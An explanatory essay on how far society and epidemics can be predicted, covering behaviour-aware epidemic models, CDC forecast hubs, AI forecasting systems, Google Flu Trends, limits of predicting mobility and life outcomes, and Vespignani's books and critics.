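The cautious-group model's lead over the mobility model is small, though statistically significant when all places are pooled. The mobility model had the better median in six of the nine places, but was clearly better only in Chicago, London and New York. The cautious-group model was clearly better in Bogotá, Gauteng and Madrid. It is still impressive that a model with no data on people's movements did as well as one with daily data. Phone data can also mislead. In Bogotá and Gauteng, people moved around less early in 2020, when the emergency was worldwide but the local epidemic was still growing. The mobility model therefore showed the epidemic starting to shrink in March or April, while cases and deaths kept rising.

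The mobility model did slightly better on the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit to past data and penalises each fitted parameter. This is partly because the mobility readings count as data, not as parameters. In Gauteng, the cautious-group model fitted the deaths more closely, yet the mobility model had a 94% probability of being the best of the three, based on BIC.

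Models that fit the same deaths can also give different estimates of how contagious the virus is. For London, the three estimates of R0 were between 2.38 and 2.77, but for Santiago the mobility model's estimate was more than twice the others. A model in which people cut their contacts sharply must have a higher R0 to produce the same deaths. An estimate of R0 therefore depends partly on what the modeller assumes about behaviour.

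Gozzi and colleagues used death figures that were corrected later, but forecasters during the pandemic had only the first reports. They also did not separate voluntary caution from obedience to government orders. None of the models includes people's reactions to published forecasts, so the study addresses only half of the problem Vespignani raised.

The cautious-group model also leaves out risk perception, which the essay's second task was meant to capture. It derives behaviour directly from deaths, and this may be wise. Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano (2025), in *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling*, analysed surveys from Italian regions during the pandemic and found that people's awareness, beliefs and trust explained their behaviour poorly.

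Newer models try to represent people's reasons for acting. In Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, precautions spread when they benefit people more than carelessness does, and the benefit grows with the number of infections. The model produces repeated waves if precautions are worthwhile once infections are high, because people relax as cases fall, and one large peak if precautions are never worthwhile. It forecast hospital admissions in four US states better than a standard model without behaviour. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses a language model to estimate people's contacts from the state of the epidemic. An epidemic model then uses those contacts to project the next week's hospital admissions, which become input to the language model.

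### The forecast hubs

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates the two projects closest to the forecasting infrastructure Vespignani imagined, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and FluSight. Research teams submit weekly forecasts for each state before anyone knows the outcome, and each project combines them into an ensemble. FluSight's ensemble is the median of the submitted forecasts.

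The ensembles predict better than a naive forecast of no change, by a much wider margin for COVID-19 than for flu. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) reports an average WIS for COVID-19 hospital admissions of 14.6 for the ensemble and 24.8 for the naive forecast, a reduction of 41%. For flu, the scores were 19.6 and 22.3, a reduction of 12%.

Evaluations of both hubs, summarised by Hong and colleagues, found that forecasts were less accurate further ahead. The COVID-19 forecasts also missed the steep rise in cases at the start of the winter 2020 wave, when a warning would have been most useful. Forecasting only a few weeks ahead partly avoids feedback, because people and governments have little time to respond. Behaviour matters more for longer forecasts. According to Hong and colleagues, an analysis of death projections collected by the CDC found that models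 simulating both transmission and people's response to it were more accurate over the long term. Yet only 38% of 276 studies that modelled COVID-19 measures tried to include behaviour.

Some individual models now outperform the ensemble. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compared flu forecasts over two seasons using the weighted interval score, where lower is better. A GLEAM model from Vespignani's laboratory averaged 33.4, against 37.7 for the median ensemble, and a statistical model from Carnegie Mellon University averaged 31.9. The GLEAM forecasts were overconfident, since their 95% ranges contained the outcome only 70% of the time.

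The most striking recent improvement came from AI. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) presents Influpaint, which adapts an image-generation technique to treat the coming weeks of a flu season as the missing part of a picture and fill them in. In FluSight's live contest, Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 by WIS in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25, although it was only 11th by relative WIS. The ensemble did poorly in 2024–25. In the paper's rankings, which also include retrospective Influpaint forecasts, it fell from 8th of 32 to 20th of 42, and the share of outcomes inside its 90% ranges fell from 86% to 76%.

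AI can also write the forecasting models. Google's system ERA, described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), produced models of COVID-19 hospital admissions and chose among them by their performance over the previous six weeks. Its forecasts for the 2024–25 season had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble. Unlike the test Influpaint won, this one was retrospective. It used data as they stood on 1 May 2025, whereas the hub's teams had only the figures available each week.

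These forecasts need a steady supply of data, but much of what became available during the pandemic was temporary. Vespignani told Northeastern that an "all-hands-on-deck effort" had provided data that researchers could not get before. Google stopped updating its mobility reports in October 2022. American hospitals' duty to report admissions, on which the hubs depend, lapsed for six months from May 2024, and *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* had to allow for the gap when it assessed FluSight. Models that infer caution from reported deaths are therefore a useful fallback, and they are also useful for the many poorer countries where mobility data are scarce or unreliable.

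### Recommendations that create their own data

On the Web, another of Vespignani's techno-social systems, predictions affect behaviour within seconds and are often self-fulfilling. If a recommender system predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains that such effects change the data that later versions of the model receive.

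Retraining a recommender on these data is like publishing the last outcome as the next forecast. If the toy town faced the same disease year after year, a forecaster who did this would publish 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5%, 41.25% and so on, gradually approaching 40%. The forecasts converge because the outcome changes by only half as much as the forecast. If people reacted so strongly that the outcome changed by more than the forecast, the errors would grow.

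Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a similar result for machine learning. Retraining settles on a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the model's error rises away from its minimum, and β is how much a change in the data alters the slope of that error. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

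A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might do better on the data that its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. A recommender that shows someone only football clips may predict every click correctly without ever collecting evidence that they would rather watch cookery.

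## The 2019 book and the wider claim that society can be predicted

Ten years after the essay, Vespignani published *L'algoritmo e l'oracolo* (Vespignani and Rijtano, 2019), a book for general readers written with the journalist Rosita Rijtano. Its subtitle means "How science predicts the future and helps us change it". The main addition in the book is machine learning, in which a program, such as a recommender system, finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

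On its English page for Vespignani's *The Oracle and the Algorithm* (2019), the publisher il Saggiatore asks whether mathematics and physics could "predict everything" and answers that, thanks to the data revolution, they can. Il Saggiatore also offered foreign publishers an English proposal under the same title, whose cover gives the surname of Vespignani's co-author, Rijtano, as Copioli. The proposal is a sales document, so its wording may differ from that of the finished book.

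In the proposal, Vespignani still treats weather forecasting as the standard to match, people as social atoms, and epidemics as the best evidence of success, but he makes larger claims. He writes that "90 percent of the things we do are easily foreseeable", and that computers could predict civil wars, gunfights and fatal accidents as they now predict the weekend's weather. He adds that psychohistory, the mathematics of mass behaviour in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, "has now become a reality". In Asimov's stories, psychohistory works only for enormous populations that don't know the predictions. But Vespignani's 90% refers to the things each of us does, and he had named people's reactions to predictions as a major obstacle in the essay.

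### Learning from the past or simulating causes

The proposal contrasts prediction from past patterns with prediction from known causes. Anyone who has lived through a few summers can forecast August temperatures without knowing why seasons exist, and machine learning does the same with patterns too complicated for people to notice. An astronomer can instead derive the seasons from the Earth's motion around the Sun. Weather models and GLEAM also predict from causes. In 2008 Chris Anderson argued in *Wired* that huge amounts of data would make such models unnecessary. Vespignani disagreed, and his main example was Google Flu Trends.

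Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some will match by accident, and the engineers had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which is popular in the same months as flu. The first version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which broke out in spring. GLEAM was not based on a similar pandemic either, but it forecast the early peak by simulating the causes of the spread.

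Google revised the system in 2009, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the 2012–13 season, the estimates reached more than double the CDC's figures. The system's average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's reports, which arrive about two weeks late. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained useful information.

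Google's repeated changes to its search engine are a more likely cause of the extra searches than news coverage of flu, which may have prompted some of them but can't explain two years of errors. In 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could lead people to search for flu more often even if they weren't ill.

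This is a serious problem for the hope Vespignani placed in proxy data in 2009. A company that records behaviour can also alter it, often without telling the researchers who use the records, whereas a satellite doesn't change the clouds it photographs. Vespignani was one of four researchers who analysed the failure, but he did not give up on such data. In *Twitter*, a reply to critics (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), he and his co-authors stressed that these problems were not inherent to big data.

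Simulations can also go badly wrong, as Vespignani's account of the Zika epidemic shows. In 2016 his team estimated how the virus would spread through the Americas. Mosquitoes carry Zika, so the team mapped where mosquitoes live, using climate data and catches from traps, and combined the map with data on where people live and travel. The first run predicted that 80% of the population would catch the virus. Vespignani judged this far too high and realised that the model left out wealth. Someone in a city flat with screens on the windows gets fewer bites than someone in a poor suburb. Once the team included socioeconomic conditions, the estimates became realistic and, according to the proposal, later events confirmed them.

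Independent estimates support his decision to reject the first result. Moore, Oidtman and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging multiple data types to estimate the size of the Zika epidemic*, used case data from 15 countries and estimated that the share of people infected ranged from 8% in Peru to 36% in Ecuador. Other studies adopted the team's approach, including *Comparing sources of mobility for modelling the epidemic spread of Zika virus*, which modelled Colombia's 33 departments. As the episode shows, modellers who simulate causes can look for a missing one when the answer is wrong. The danger is that they may add causes only until the answer looks plausible, and so stop too early or add the wrong ones.

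The team's work on Ebola in 2014 was more cautious than the book's publicity. According to the Italian blurb for *L'algoritmo e l'oracolo*, Vespignani received a call in August 2014 about an epidemic in Guinea that would soon infect the rest of the world, and his team foresaw its spread months in advance. The team's paper, published on 2 September (Gomes, Pastore y Piontti and colleagues, 2014, *Assessing the International Spreading Risk*), extended GLEAM to cover infection in hospitals and at funerals. Gomes and colleagues estimated R0 at between 1.5 and 2, and found that the short-term risk of spread beyond Africa was small but not negligible. Ebola reached a few countries on other continents, but nearly all the cases were in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

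### Where people will be

The proposal gives no source for the 90% figure, but it resembles a 2010 result from Song and colleagues, who calculated that an ideal algorithm could predict a typical phone user's location up to 93% of the time. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) calls their paper seminal.

Song and colleagues used three months of phone-tower records for 45,000 people. They divided each person's time into hours and estimated how uncertain the next hour's location was, given everywhere the person had been before. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. If someone were equally likely to be in any of 64 places, the entropy would be log₂ 64 = 6 bits. For a typical user it was 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 equally likely places.

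A formula known as Fano's inequality converts entropy into a limit on prediction. For a person with entropy S who visits N places, the highest possible success rate, Π, is the solution of

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the prediction is right, and the last term measures the uncertainty about where the person is when it is wrong. With N = 64 and Π = 0.93, the right-hand side is 0.37 + 0.07 × 5.98 = 0.79, close to the measured 0.8 bits.

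This is an upper limit, not the accuracy of an actual algorithm. Guessing the place where a person was usually found at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time, and about 90% at night, when most people are at home. Locations are also easy to predict at this scale, because a tower covers about three square kilometres and people rarely leave an area that size within an hour.

Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, measured how much this matters, using location data from the phones of 604 people, most of them students in Copenhagen. At a resolution similar to that of Song and colleagues, the limit was 95.5%, but a program that always guessed that a person would stay in the same place was right 88.3% of the time. When they removed the time people spent staying in one place and predicted only where each person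 would go next, the limit fell to 71.1%, and a simple method that picked the most common next stop was right 39.8% of the time.

A study of Haiti after the 2010 earthquake is more encouraging for Vespignani. He had feared that disasters make people behave in unknown ways, yet the upper limit on how accurately people's locations could be predicted remained as high as 85%. But people's movements can be regular after a disaster even if no one could have foreseen the new pattern.

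### How lives turn out

Predicting the larger events in a person's life is much harder. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families whom researchers had followed since a child's birth: the child's school grades and perseverance, and the family's material hardship, eviction, layoff and job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes how the organisers kept some of the results hidden and used them to score the predictions.

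The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complex methods with thousands of variables did little better than a simple model with four. To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the long-running study. They concluded that the sources of unpredictability may apply broadly to other predictions about people's lives.

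One possible objection is that the Challenge had too few families and used outdated methods. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested this objection under much better conditions in *Births are difficult to predict*. In their contest, researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In the first phase, 147 researchers worked with a survey of 1,382 people. Twelve teams then got access to government registers covering about 6 million people.

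The contest used the F1 score, which combines precision, P (the share of predicted births that happened), and recall, R (the share of actual births that the model predicted). The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect score is 1.

| Sivak and colleagues' best models | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Survey | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |

Part of the survey's lead arose because births were more common in its sample, but the register model did no better than the survey model when Sivak and colleagues tested both on the same people. The survey included a question about whether people intended to have a child, which registers cannot show. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64, and most of the contestants' survey models failed to beat it. Two newer methods, a fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on life histories, each scored 0.57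 on the registers, slightly below an established method based on decision trees. More data would probably not help much, since the best register model improved little when trained on more than 100,000 people.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score that any prediction could reach. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were known exactly, and left conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance. Even then, the highest possible score was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data set and on how many births result from failed contraception. These three kinds of chance therefore explain only part of the gap between the best models and a perfect score. Sivak and colleagues attribute the rest to imperfect data and methods and to kinds of chance they did not simulate.

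These results are strong evidence against a claim that 90% of what each of us does is foreseeable, but weaker evidence against the essay's original idea of predicting aggregates. Suppose that each of a million people has a 15% chance of having a child, independently of the others. The expected number of parents is 150,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 357. A forecaster can then predict the total to within half a per cent without knowing which people will become parents. But this works only if people's outcomes are independent and the forecaster knows the 15%. A recession or a pandemic changes everyone's chances at once, and the resulting error doesn't average out in a larger population.

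### Forecasts from language models

Many questions about society concern a single event, such as whether a company will apply for a stock-market listing by a certain date. Simulations like GLEAM can't forecast such events because nobody has equations for them, but AI systems built on language models can, and they have improved quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

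Four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, but people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly concluded that AI models had probably caught up with "superforecasters" (people with exceptional forecasting records) on its benchmark, ForecastBench.

This approach to prediction differs from the one Vespignani described in 2009. The bots don't need a model of how a society works, and they can forecast both company news and elections without new equations. They have come closer than simulations to the book's promise of forecasts on almost any subject. However, matching the best human forecasters doesn't make events predictable, since both the bots and the people may be far from certain about the same question. A health minister also can't learn from the probability of one event what closing the schools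 would achieve, which is the kind of question researchers can explore with GLEAM.

### Two Italian criticisms

The physicists Luca Gammaitoni and Angelo Vulpiani published a more sceptical book the same year, *Perché è difficile prevedere il futuro* ("Why It Is Difficult to Predict the Future"). According to Barone (2019), in *La difficile arte di fare previsioni, soprattutto sul futuro*, they say that a scientific forecast must be precise and checkable, and that the forecaster must not be able to influence the outcome. A published epidemic forecast may fail the last condition, since people can react to it.

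Gammaitoni and Vulpiani rank forecasts by difficulty. The motion of two planets is easy to predict because the equations are known and simple to solve. The weather is harder because it is chaotic, meaning that small errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Financial markets have no such equations, so forecasters have only past data. Epidemics fall somewhere between the last two, with usable equations for contagion but only rough ones for behaviour.

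They agree with Vespignani that data cannot replace models, and they give a mathematical reason. A forecaster could try to predict tomorrow's weather by finding a past day like today. Say two days match on a variable if its values on both days fall in the same tenth of its range. Then one past day in ten will match today on a single variable, but only one in 10¹⁰ will match on ten independent variables. The forecaster would need about 27 million years of daily records to expect one such match.

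The argument is sound for this method, but machine learning turned out to be more capable than it implied. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on four decades of weather data, forecast the weather up to ten days ahead more accurately than the leading physical model on most measures. It learned general rules for how the weather changes, so it didn't need to find a matching day in the past. Theory still helped, because meteorologists had used a physical model to reconstruct the weather records GraphCast trained on.

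The sociologist Elena Esposito takes the book's comparison between algorithms and oracles more seriously than may have been intended. In *Digitale Prognose* (Esposito, 2021), she argues that machine learning uses the tools of statistics but resembles divination. Since the eighteenth century, statisticians have described averages and accepted that individual cases are uncertain. In her account, an algorithm, like a diviner, predicts what will happen to a particular person and intervenes in that person's future. Her argument fits the book's chapter on predicting divorces and individual risks of disease much better than it fits GLEAM, which forecasts probabilities for whole populations.

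Esposito's other objection applies even to accurate predictions. In *Unpredictability* (Esposito, 2020), she warns that predictions can be self-fulfilling or lead to pre-emptive policies that close off future possibilities. For example, if the police clear a square because an algorithm predicts a riot, nobody will know whether one would have happened.

### Who owns the oracle

Vespignani raised a similar worry in the proposal. In 2016 the Chinese search company Baidu announced a system for predicting where large crowds would form. The system could prevent fatal crushes, but Vespignani wrote that a government might one day use it to suppress protests, which he said "borders on dystopia".

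His other example was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used data from the Facebook accounts of 50 million Americans to profile voters and send them tailored messages. Facebook later put the number of accounts at up to 87 million. The consultancy's parent company, SCL Group, ran campaigns around the world with the explicit aim of changing behaviour, as Laterza describes in *Could Cambridge Analytica Have Delivered Donald Trump's 2016 Presidential Victory?* How many votes Cambridge Analytica changed remains disputed, but it harmed people's privacy either way, because most of them had never agreed to this use of their data.

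In the book's epilogue, Vespignani compares prediction with nuclear physics. Governments and international agencies supervised nuclear technology, but private technology companies now own both the method of prediction and the data, which he calls its "plutonium". He expects a divide between governments that can predict and governments that cannot, and thinks those with predictive power will prefer to hide it. He considers university research the only check, because it shows the public what prediction can do, but the companies release little data to universities.

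The Dutch birth contest offers one alternative. Its organisers let outside researchers work with records of the whole population, but only inside a secure system from which they could not export data about individuals. This works because a public agency holds the records, but it does not give researchers access to the data that companies keep for themselves.

### After COVID-19

The pandemic made Vespignani more cautious in public. In *Vespignani*, an interview by Capocci (2022), he said nobody could predict which way the virus would move after the Omicron variant. Capocci described him as one of the few scientists in the public debate who had been able to say "I don't know". A model like GLEAM can calculate how a known variant will spread, but the next variant depends on mutations it doesn't predict.

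His next book, *I piani del nemico* ("The Enemy's Plans"; Vespignani, 2022), has a narrower subject, the science of forecasting in times of crisis. It opens with the diary of an imagined flu pandemic in 2012, starting with 15 cases near Novosibirsk in Siberia. Within a month there are 200 confirmed cases, but the forecasters think the true number may be ten times higher. Flights have already carried the virus to Moscow, and the Kremlin is keeping schools and airports open. The forecasters have supercomputers on two continents, but no reliable case counts and no power over the authorities' decisions.

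In March 2025 Vespignani testified about the first wave of COVID-19 before an Italian parliamentary inquiry (Commissione parlamentare di inchiesta, *Resoconto stenografico n. 27*, 2025). Slides submitted to the inquiry distinguish forecasts from scenarios and describe statistical models as effective for short-term trends. They also list hybrid models, which combine simulated causes with patterns learned from data to make forecasts more accurate and easier to interpret.
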